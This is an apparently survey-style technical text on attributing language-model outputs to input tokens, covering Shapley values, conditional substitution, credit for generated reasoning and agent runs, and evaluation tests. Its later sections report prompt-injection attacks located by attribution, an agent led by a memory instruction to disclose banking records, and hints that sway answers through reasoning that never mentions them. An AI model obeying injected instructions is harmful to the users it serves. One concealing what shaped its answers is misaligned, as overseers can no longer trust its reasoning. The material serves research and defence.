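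In one example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gave 0.457. Another method averages the results over many replacement words, weighting each by the probability BERT gives it in that gap. BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001. In 500 explanations of film-review sentences, words that annotators had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with padding.

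A conditional score compares a word with the words that usually appear in its place. In a review that calls a film a bit disappointing, "bit" counted against the negative class because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the review more negative. Replacing "bit" with padding did not reveal this.

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a probability below 0.00001. *Double Trouble* (2021) kept only the ten most likely candidates and got almost the same result in a deletion test, 0.4732 against 0.4783, where lower is better. But the two versions' word scores had an average correlation of only 0.72, so the shortcut can noticeably change the explanation of a single sentence.

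### The doctor and his patient

In their paper on *XPrompt*, a method since renamed JoPA, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) illustrate redundancy with the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If we remove "doctor", the model can infer it from "his patient", and if we remove "patient", the model can infer it from "doctor". Removing one word at a time therefore gives both nouns low scores and, according to Chang and colleagues, makes "his" look like the most important word.

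Suppose we measure how similar each new story is to the original. The similarity is 1 with both nouns, 0.9 with either one missing and 0.2 with both missing. Leave-one-out gives each noun 0.1, although removing both lowers the similarity by 0.8. If we keep the other words and compute Shapley values for the two nouns, each gets (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. Replacing a noun with a likely substitute can make the problem worse, because a language model filling the gap before "and his patient" would often write "doctor" again.

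This redundancy is independent of mixing inside the network. A lookup table that stores a story for every prompt has no hidden states, but it could show the same redundancy. The copying model from the first section mixes its two tokens but has no redundancy, and leave-one-out gives token A full credit.

Two words can be statistically dependent without being redundant. "Doctor" and "patient" often occur together, but they are redundant for the story only if the model responds in much the same way to either one. If a model used only "doctor", deleting that word would change its story. Replacing the word with a likely substitute would often change the story little, because the substitute would often be "doctor" again.

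Chang and colleagues search for a set $K$ of $k$ tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original output $y$:

$$\max_{|K|=k}\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{-K}).$$

The search starts with the $k$ tokens that have the largest gradients. It then repeatedly swaps a token in the set for one outside it and keeps the swap if the probability of the original output falls. The tests used sets of three tokens on LLaMA-2 7B Chat. On a news dataset, removing the tokens chosen by this method reduced the probability of the original output to 0.604 times its previous value, compared with 0.817 for integrated gradients, 0.910 for leave-one-out and 0.944 for random tokens.

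The search minimises this same probability, which gave it an advantage. However, the newly generated texts also overlapped less with the originals, scoring 0.612 against 0.701 for leave-one-out on a measure of shared word sequences. For another model, Vicuna 7B, the two methods were much closer on this dataset, at 0.448 and 0.459. The search returns only a set of words, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

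### Using the model's own probabilities

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model they are explaining to supply the substitutes. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{-\mu})}.$$

The denominator is the probability of the response when the token at $\mu$ is unknown. It is a weighted sum over the vocabulary:

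$$P(r \mid p_{-\mu}) = \sum_w P(r \mid p_{\mu \to w})\,B(w),$$

where $p_{\mu \to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ at position $\mu$, and $B(w)$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt. A text-generating model predicts from left to right, so it doesn't provide $B(w)$ directly. Bayes' rule gives

$$B(w) \propto P(w \mid p_{<\mu})\,P(p_{>\mu} \mid p_{<\mu}, w).$$

The first factor is how likely $w$ is after the earlier words, and the second is how likely the later words are after $w$. Dividing by the total over the vocabulary makes the weights add up to 1.

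Suppose only "doctor" and "man" could follow "Write a story about the", with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose also that "and his patient" comes next with a probability of 0.09 after "doctor" and 0.001 after "man". The products are 0.009 and 0.0009, so "doctor" gets a weight of 10/11 and "man" gets 1/11. If the response has a probability of 0.10 with "doctor" and 0.02 with "man", the weighted average is about 0.093, and the score of "doctor" is log(0.10/0.093) ≈ 0.08. Replacing "doctor" with "man" outright would give a score of log(0.10/0.02) = log 5 ≈ 1.61.

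The formula always gives low scores to words that the context implies. The original token is one of the terms in the sum, so the denominator is at least $P(r \mid p)\,B(p_\mu)$, and the score cannot exceed $\log(1/B(p_\mu))$. In the example, this limit is about 0.095 for any response.

A token that the model ignores gets a score of exactly 0. If the response has the same probability with every $w$, that probability factors out of the sum, the weights add up to 1, and the ratio is 1. Conditional Shapley values can give an ignored input a nonzero score, as the previous section showed with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, whose inputs are always equal. At (1, 1), the scores are as follows.

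| Score | $x_1$, which the function reads | $x_2$, which it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional leave-one-out | 1/2 | 0 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Unlike the conditional Shapley value, leave-one-out never credits $x_2$ for revealing $x_1$, because it always keeps $x_1$ when it removes $x_2$. But conditional leave-one-out also gives $x_1$ a score of 0, because $x_2$ reveals the value we removed. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a token.

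Shilpika and colleagues also calculate the entropy of $B$, which is low when the context leaves few plausible tokens for a position. The entropy helps to interpret scores near 0. If it is high, many different tokens could fill the position and the response hardly depends on which one does. If it is low, the context may already imply the token, so the score is weak evidence about whether the model uses it.

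They applied the method to seven prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Most scores near 0 coincided with low entropy, except in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The researchers take this exception as a sign that these models learned the distribution of their training text less well. But a prompt can contain details that don't matter to the response, so a few such tokens are weak evidence of poor training.

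A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more likely. In a prompt that began with "Passage:", the fragment "age" had a negative score for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and "entence", the end of "Sentence", would have made the response more likely. The model's original answer to the prompt's question was muddled, but changing "Passage" to "Sentence" or to the nonsense word "Passentence" produced a coherent one.

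In tests on six of the models, the method was usually better than or close to five others, including LIME, leave-one-out and ReAgent, which also uses plausible replacements. The tests used only seven prompts, so this evidence is limited. The method also takes a lot of computation because it sums over the whole vocabulary at every position. A prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 would require about a million model runs, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most likely tokens, as the earlier work with BERT did. The method also requires the model's probabilities for the words of the prompt, which many commercial services don't provide.

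### When the model samples its answers

Chatbots usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can give different outputs. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine how this affects Shapley's axioms. They score each set of inputs by how similar the model's answer to that set is to its answer to the full prompt.

With two words, the payoff for the first word alone is added in that word's score and subtracted in the other word's score. If the model produces the same answer both times, the two terms cancel. If its answers differ, with a payoff of 0.6 in the first score and 0.8 in the second, the total is off by (0.6 − 0.8)/2 = −0.1, and the scores no longer add up to the full change. The table shows which axioms hold for four methods, according to Naudot and colleagues, and roughly how many model calls each needs for $n$ inputs.

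| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new sample each time | Fails | Holds | Holds | $n \cdot 2^n$ |
| Shapley value, one stored answer per set | Holds | Holds | Holds | $2^n$ |
| Shapley values within sliding windows of $w$ inputs | Fails | Fails | Holds | $(n - w + 1) \cdot 2^w$ |
| Leave-one-out | Fails | Holds | Holds | $n + 1$ |

The guarantees for symmetry and dummy apply only if the sampled payoffs happen to be equal, as Naudot and colleagues acknowledge. A word with no real effect usually gets a nonzero score because two samples differ by chance. Storing the answers makes the scores add up but doesn't remove this randomness, and it makes the model seem more consistent than it is.

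Averaging many samples for each set reduces the error. The expected payoffs form an ordinary value function, so their Shapley values satisfy every axiom. The estimates approach these values as the number of samples grows, but with finitely many samples the total can still be slightly off.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) replaces a token with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and samples many answers to the original and altered prompts. It then compares the distributions of answers to test whether answers to different prompts differ more than answers to the same prompt. In one illustration, this showed that a model's legal advice depended on a person's name. The method measures sensitivity to a small change in meaning rather than the effect of removing a word. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" in a story may not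 change the answers, even if the story depends on there being a doctor.

### Why effects in a transformer don't simply add up

Redundancy can also arise within a single attention head, because the weights always sum to 1. Suppose a head has weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on positions with values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 0.8. If we delete the first position, the softmax rescales the remaining weights to 2/3 and 1/3, and the output falls by only 0.13. Deleting the second position has the same effect. Deleting both lowers the output by 0.8, three times the sum of the separate effects. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) derives the general formula for models that process images. If $o$ is the head's output and $u_j$ is the value at position $j$, deleting the set $S$ changes the output by

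$$\frac{\sum_{j \in S} a_j\,(o - u_j)}{1 - \sum_{j \in S} a_j}.$$

The deleted positions share a denominator, so their joint effect is generally not the sum of their separate effects.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves more broadly that, apart from trivial cases, a transformer without position information cannot represent an additive model for texts of every length. An additive model gives each token a weight and adds the weights up, so "perfect perfect" should score higher than "perfect". A transformer averages the identical value vectors instead, and the average stays the same however often the word appears.

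Position information could in theory let a transformer tell the lengths apart, but Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of realistic size could not learn the necessary correction. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which all use position information, on artificial data that followed an additive rule. The models' outputs stayed almost constant as the word "perfect" was repeated.

The proof depends on texts of different lengths, so it applies to deletion but not necessarily to placeholders. If the length stays at $n$, a head that attends equally to every position returns the average of the tokens' values, and multiplying by $n$ gives their sum. The result shows that we can't expect to predict the effect of deleting several tokens by adding up their scores, but it doesn't invalidate Shapley values, which are defined for any value function.

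Leemann and colleagues propose two scores per token, a value $v$ and an importance $s$. Their model, SLALOM, predicts the log-odds of a class as

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose "great" has $v = 2$ and $s = 1$, while "the" has $v = 0.5$ and $s = -2$. Alone, "the" gives an output of 0.5, but adding it to "great" lowers the output from 2 to 1.93 because it takes a little weight from "great", which has a higher $v$. A single score could not express both effects.

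SLALOM predicted the output after the removal of up to ten random tokens with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor. It was no better than SHAP at ranking tokens for deletion, where both averaged 0.032. SLALOM's second score therefore helps mainly in predicting the effect of removing several tokens.

### Scoring words together

An interaction score measures how far the effect of two words together differs from the sum of their separate effects:

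$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

For "Paris" and the tower in the first section, where either mention was enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the model needs both, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The interaction therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same Shapley values. For the doctor and patient, it is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the negative sign indicates redundancy.

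The number of word combinations makes this difficult. A prompt of 1,000 words has about 166 million groups of three, and earlier methods could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to mask, then decodes the important groups from the model's outputs. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, 1,000 inputs take roughly 38,000 model runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up, is designed to need fewer runs.

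On long inputs, SPEX predicted outputs under random masking up to 20% better than methods with one score per input. It also gave a more informative explanation of a mistake by GPT-4o mini on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no need to pull the lever. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model had responded to the familiar version of the puzzle.

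SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and people may find long lists of interactions hard to interpret. SPEX also depends on how the analyst removes words. For text, Kang and colleagues use a mask token, which has the problems already described.

### When to score phrases or sentences

A phrase is a better unit than its tokens when its parts carry the meaning only together, as in "green hand", "never fails" or a name that the model splits into pieces. Scoring a phrase means removing all of it at once, so redundancy among its words no longer lowers the score. For example, removing "the doctor and his patient" as a unit shows the phrase's full effect on the story, which separate scores for its nouns don't show.

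Removing whole sentences works well for finding where an answer came from. The remaining text is usually grammatical, and a prompt with ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets, few enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. Kang and colleagues removed sentences to study questions whose answers required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three that SPEX found matched the sentences human annotators had marked.

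Single tokens are still the right unit to score when a report is about the effect of a particular word, such as "not", a number or a person's name. A score for the whole sentence could not show whether the name in a legal question affected the advice.

An analyst can also start with large units and then look inside the important ones. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) first scores documents, then the sentences in high-scoring documents, and finally the words in high-scoring sentences. Together with other speedups, this cut the time for token scores on long inputs from hours to minutes. Leave-one-out would be risky for the first step, because two documents that contain the same answer would both score low and be discarded. Shapley values would credit both, but the search could still miss a document in which one sentence raises the probability of the answer and another lowers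 it by the same amount, since the document's total score may be near 0.

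## Should tokens the model wrote itself receive credit?

A model's own tokens should receive credit if we want to explain how it predicted the next token. If we want to measure the prompt's influence, scores that stop at those tokens understate it, because the tokens only passed that influence on.

The two questions differ because a language model writes one token at a time and then reads each new token as input. The probability of a response $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ is

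$$p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

A method that explains one factor of this product treats the text written so far like any other input. That text carries information forward, much as mixing inside the network does, except that the text is visible.

### Five choices behind a score

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that token scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst states five choices:

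- **Score:** the number to explain, such as a token's logit or log-probability.
- **What to hold fixed:** parts of the input that stay in the computation at their actual values, but that the method does not vary.
- **Output:** a single token, a phrase or the whole response.
- **Process:** how the model generates text, for example from left to right or by gradually filling in masked tokens.
- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that may receive credit.

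Suppose a model translates "The dog is black." into French as "Le chien est noir." Nguyen describes three settings for models that write from left to right.

| Setting | Output | Held fixed | Eligible | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Nothing | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Which earlier tokens helped to predict "noir"? |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | Prompt | Which prompt tokens explain "noir", given the words before it? |
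| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | The whole translation | Prompt | Which prompt tokens explain the translation? |

With integrated gradients, the local setting gives most of the credit to "Le chien est", while the prompt-conditioned setting gives most of it to "black". Both results are correct, because the two settings measure different things.

### How much credit a model's own tokens took

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. The model answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. In the local setting, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit, counting positive and negative scores alike. The question received 25%, the system prompt, which holds general instructions, received 10%, and formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the start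 of the text, received the remaining 36%.

Part of the 29% credited to the model's own words is the question's indirect influence, because the model wrote those words in response to the question. Concluding that the question mattered less than those words would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Nguyen gives the example of a summary that contains an invented fact. If the preceding words of the summary score highly and the source document does not, an analyst may decide that the document played no part. They might then change how the model generates text, even though a passage in the document caused the error.

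Nguyen also changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Local and prompt-conditioned setting | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because a token's log-probability rises whenever its probability does. At any single point, their gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every input token, so a plain gradient would rank the input tokens identically for both. Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path, and the factor changes along that path, so the two rankings can differ.

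Numerical error may account for some of these differences. Integrated gradients scores should sum to the change in the model's output, but on this model the sum typically missed the actual change by 47% to 121%, depending on the number of steps along the path. The model switches abruptly between feed-forward blocks along the path, and gradients don't capture these jumps. When Nguyen fixed the choice of blocks, the typical error fell to 17% with 200 steps. The rankings were still informative, beating random rankings in a deletion test for 91% of the generated tokens. The credit percentages come from short answers and could be very different for long reasoning.

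### The prompt's direct and total effects

Holding the model's written text fixed avoids crediting that text, but it also leaves out the effect the prompt had by shaping it. Suppose the prompt is "Mia has 3 apples and buys 4 more. Is the total odd or even?" The model writes "3 + 4 = 7, so the total is" and then "odd". To measure the effect of the number 4, we change it to 5 and either keep the written sum or let the model write a new one. Suppose the probabilities of "odd" are as follows.

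| Number in the prompt | Sum in the written text | Probability of "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0.01 |

The direct effect, with the written text held fixed, is 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. The total effect, when the model generates the text again, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Nearly all of the number's influence passes through the written sum, so the prompt-conditioned setting would make the number look almost irrelevant.

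When the model samples its text, the total effect is a difference between averages. If $m$ is the written text, $a$ the answer and $x'$ the changed prompt, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m \mid x)}\bigl[p(a \mid x, m)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m \mid x')}\bigl[p(a \mid x', m)\bigr].$$

The span-level setting captures a total effect without new samples because it scores the probability that the model writes exactly this response. Changing 4 to 5 in the prompt makes "3 + 4 = 7" very unlikely, so the score drops. But the score also drops if a change to the prompt only leads the model to word the same answer differently. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) add in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* that responses with similar meanings can have different attributions, so the explanation of one response may not hold for a paraphrase.

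The distinction between direct and total effects comes from causal theory. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) also defines an indirect effect as the change in the outcome when we leave the cause alone but give the intermediate variable the value it would have had if the cause had changed. In the apple example, we keep the 4 in the prompt but insert "3 + 5 = 8", which gives an indirect effect of 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96.

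Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but they don't always. Pearl describes a drug that helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, which the patient takes only when given the drug. The direct effect is zero because the drug doesn't help without aspirin. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment works.

The same can happen when a prompt includes the hint "The professor chose B". Suppose the model writes "I agree with the professor" and answers B. If we remove the hint, that sentence no longer reveals which option the professor chose. If we keep the hint but substitute reasoning the model wrote before seeing it, the model may keep to its earlier conclusion. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats a small direct effect as a sign that the intermediate variable captures most of the effect, but here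 the written text has its effect only together with the prompt.

### Separating the two routes in practice

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both routes by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. For the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written with it. They used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

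When the hint was a professor's opinion, its indirect effect through the written reasoning was clearly above zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets, and its direct effect was often about as large. A hint in the question's metadata worked mostly directly, while black squares marking the suggested option worked mostly through the reasoning. A prompt token can therefore influence the answer through the written reasoning even when it isn't mentioned there.

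In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined where this influence builds up in the reasoning. They took reasoning that a DeepSeek model had written after a hint, moved its first few sentences to the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. Across 40 questions, the share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they moved more sentences. No single sentence accounted for the hint's influence, so an analyst who looks for one high-scoring sentence could miss that influence.

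But written steps don't always determine the answer. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), intermediate steps largely agreed with the models' answers, but editing the steps weakened that agreement. Models that could solve a task directly depended less on their written steps. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of a prompt's influence passes through the text for each model and task.

### Passing credit back to the prompt

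Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose CAGE, a method that passes the credit of generated tokens back to the prompt. Many existing methods score all earlier tokens for each generated token, discard the scores of generated ones and add up the rest. CAGE keeps the scores of generated tokens. It sets negative scores to 0 and rescales the others so that the credit for each generated token sums to 1. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s credit that goes to token $j$, the credit along all paths is

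$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum has finitely many nonzero terms because a token can draw only on earlier ones.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes a reasoning sentence and then an answer. Of the credit for the reasoning sentence, 0.8 goes to the first prompt sentence and 0.2 to the second. Of the credit for the answer, 0.1 goes to the first prompt sentence, 0.2 to the second and 0.7 to the reasoning sentence.

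| Credit for the answer | First prompt sentence | Second prompt sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct credit only | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CAGE | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34 |

CAGE uses attention rollout's calculation with generated tokens in place of layers, and it has some of the same weaknesses. It ignores negative influence and assumes that influence passes on in fixed proportions. It also returns all credit to the prompt, even when chance played a part. If a model picks a character's name at random while writing a story, CAGE credits the prompt for later uses of the name, although another sample might have contained a different one.

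Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They removed prompt sentences in order from highest score to lowest and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than direct credit in all 80 comparisons in the main results, with average gains of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a third. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

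Their other test is less convincing. It used maths questions with irrelevant sentences inserted, and counted a relevant sentence as covered if it received between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would get if the credit were split equally among the relevant sentences. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But in the example Walker and Ewetz show, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, so a method that gave every sentence the same score would cover all the relevant ones.

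Two papers from 2026 apply similar ideas to conversations and images. *Tokengeist* traces a chatbot's statement back through its earlier turns, up to eight steps by default. *Tracing the Evidence* includes image tokens among the possible sources, so part of an image can receive credit through the reasoning it led to.

### Resampling the reasoning

CAGE works with one fixed text, so it can't show what the model would have written instead. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, addressed this by generating reasoning again from different points. For each sentence $S_i$, they produced 100 continuations that started with a new sentence $T_i$ in its place and 100 that kept $S_i$. They discarded new sentences that meant much the same as the original and compared the final answers:

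$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr].$$

$A$ is the answer after the original sentence, and $A'$ is the answer after a replacement. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0 if their distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

The experiment used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and ten maths problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step influenced the answer more than sentences that calculated something.

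An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, gave a different result. Calculations mattered most in that test because the model could use their results immediately. The test misses the importance of a plan whose calculations come later.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal, and the share of correct final answers rose sharply. The forced-answer test did not detect this change because the model had not yet done the conversion.

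Resampling measures a sentence's total effect. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed, with the text kept the same. The two measures had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the measures capture different effects, but blocking attention also puts the model in a state it was not trained on.

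In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) instead delete a sentence and measure the change in the log-probability of every later sentence in the same text. On a set of school maths problems, this method predicted the effects of deletions up to 15–30% better than blocking attention, depending on the model. It needs about one model run per sentence, whereas sampling 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences would take 14,400 runs. But like blocking, it can't show how the reasoning would have developed without the deleted sentence.

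After resampling removes an idea, the model may state it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea stays out of the text, count the attempts this takes, and then measure the effect on the outcome.

### What made an agent act?

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as an email program and reading their results. Its input comes to include the user's instructions, its own earlier messages, tool results and stored memories. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,351 agent runs, each labeled with the component that mainly caused a particular action. In one run, an instruction in the agent's memory led it to disclose banking records.

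They tested two simple methods. The incremental method reveals the components in order and records how much each one raises the log-probability of the action. The leave-one-out method here removes whole components but keeps what the agent wrote afterwards. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Behaviour | Records tested | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
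| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

If a user's request appears in the prompt and again in the agent's own plan, the incremental method credits the first mention, while leave-one-out may credit neither, as with "Paris" and the tower. This may explain why leave-one-out did worse on ordinary tasks, where the agent's earlier steps often reflect the request.

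Leave-one-out also did much worse when other components stood between the cause and the action. For unsafe actions, its success rate was 85% when the cause came immediately before the action and 37% otherwise. The corresponding rates were 95% and 45% for refusals, and 100% and 12% for ordinary tasks. The 100% means little because those records usually had only two candidates.

For some unsafe actions, the benchmark also labels other components that contributed. Attack chains contain earlier steps that spread an attacker's influence, and execution chains contain the steps that carried out the action. Leave-one-out ranked 64% to 90% of the execution steps among its top three components, depending on the source of the records, but only 21% to 29% of the attack steps. We would expect this from a method that keeps later text fixed, because an early manipulation can have most of its effect through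 what the agent does next.

A language model helped produce the labels, which give exactly one main cause even where other explanations are plausible. The labels are judgements about existing runs, so ranking the labelled cause first does not prove that the agent would have acted differently without it. Testing that would require removing the labelled cause and rerunning the agent from that point.

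## How can a token score be tested?

We can test a token score by checking a prediction that follows from it, usually that the output will change if we remove the highest-scoring tokens. No one can look up a token's true contribution, so every test compares the scores with something else: the measured effect of removing tokens, a cause researchers planted in the prompt, or passages people marked as relevant. A method can do well on one test and badly on another.

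### Deleting and restoring tokens

A deletion test masks the highest-scoring tokens and records how far the probability of the original output falls. An insertion test starts from a masked prompt, restores the same tokens and records how far the probability rises. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of a text classifier for dementia, writes the two measures as

$$\Delta_{\text{del}} = P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{masked}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ins}} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{start}}.$$

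The second measure adds information only if the starting prompt is also missing tokens other than the selected ones. Otherwise, restoring the selected tokens recreates the original prompt, and the two differences are equal.

Deletion and insertion tests can give conflicting results when tokens are redundant. In the example with "Paris" and the tower, deleting "Paris" leaves the answer unchanged, but adding "Paris" to a prompt that mentions neither is enough to produce the answer. A method that ranks "Paris" first therefore fails the deletion test and passes the insertion test.

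Researchers usually repeat these tests with different numbers of tokens. Hase and colleagues measure sufficiency by keeping only the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens and averaging the fall in the model's confidence. A smaller fall is better. They measure comprehensiveness by removing those tokens instead, in which case a larger fall is better.

Some newer tests remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. When such a test measures sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 stays in the prompt 80% of the time. Huang and Chan point out that this can reward methods whose scores are higher on average. Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 keep an average of 1.2 out of two tokens, while scores of 0.4 and 0.2 keep only 0.6, even though the ratio between the scores is the same. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same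 expected share of tokens. With this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency. *Noiser* (2025) and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* used the uncorrected tests, so their results may partly reflect the size of the scores.

### Predicting the effect of random removals

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also tests the scores of low-scoring tokens. The analyst removes many random sets of tokens or sentences and, for each set, adds up the scores of what remains. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities of the original response measured after each removal. It is 1 if the scores put all the removals in the right order.

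Each prediction is a sum of token scores, so the LDS can be high only if the tokens' effects are roughly additive. In the example with "Paris" and the tower, scores of 1/2 each give predictions of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 for the four possible prompts, but the actual values are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The LDS is 0.82, and no other pair of scores gives a higher one.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) computes scores by fitting this kind of prediction directly. It removes each sentence of a text with probability 1/2, records the probability $p$ of the original response, and repeats this with new random removals. It then fits a linear model to $\log(p/(1-p))$ using the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly 0. Each sentence's weight is its score.

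This works with few removals because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of removals needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that affect the statement. In tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 removals consistently matched or beat scores from attention, gradients, semantic similarity and leave-one-out.

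ContextCite's LDS was lower for single words than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a statement may depend on many words, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information. Suppose ten sentences each contain the answer and any one of them is enough. Each sentence then matters only when the other nine have been randomly removed, which happens one time in 512. If we fit the probability itself, each sentence gets a weight of about 0.002, although removing all ten would change the answer. They recommend checking the fit on additional removals, but that would rarely reveal this problem, because 1,023 of the 1,024 possible subsets contain at least one of the ten sentences.

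### Planted causes

An analyst can also plant a cause in the prompt and check whether it gets the highest score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to override the user's request. For Llama-3-8B, their method, ContextCite, ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. For Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of a similarly small set of automatically generated ones.

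One of the errors shows a weakness of the test. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. That sentence probably caused the refusal, because the model also refused when the article contained no planted attack. The test treated the attack as the cause, so it counted a plausible attribution as an error.

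Planted causes are also easier to find than many natural ones. An injected instruction is strong and is in one place, whereas the hints Macar and colleagues studied influenced the answer gradually over many sentences of reasoning.

### Why agreement with people is not faithfulness

Some benchmarks compare scores with passages that people marked as evidence for the answer. This measures plausibility, or how well an explanation matches what people expect. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because annotators judge the text without observing what the model does with it.

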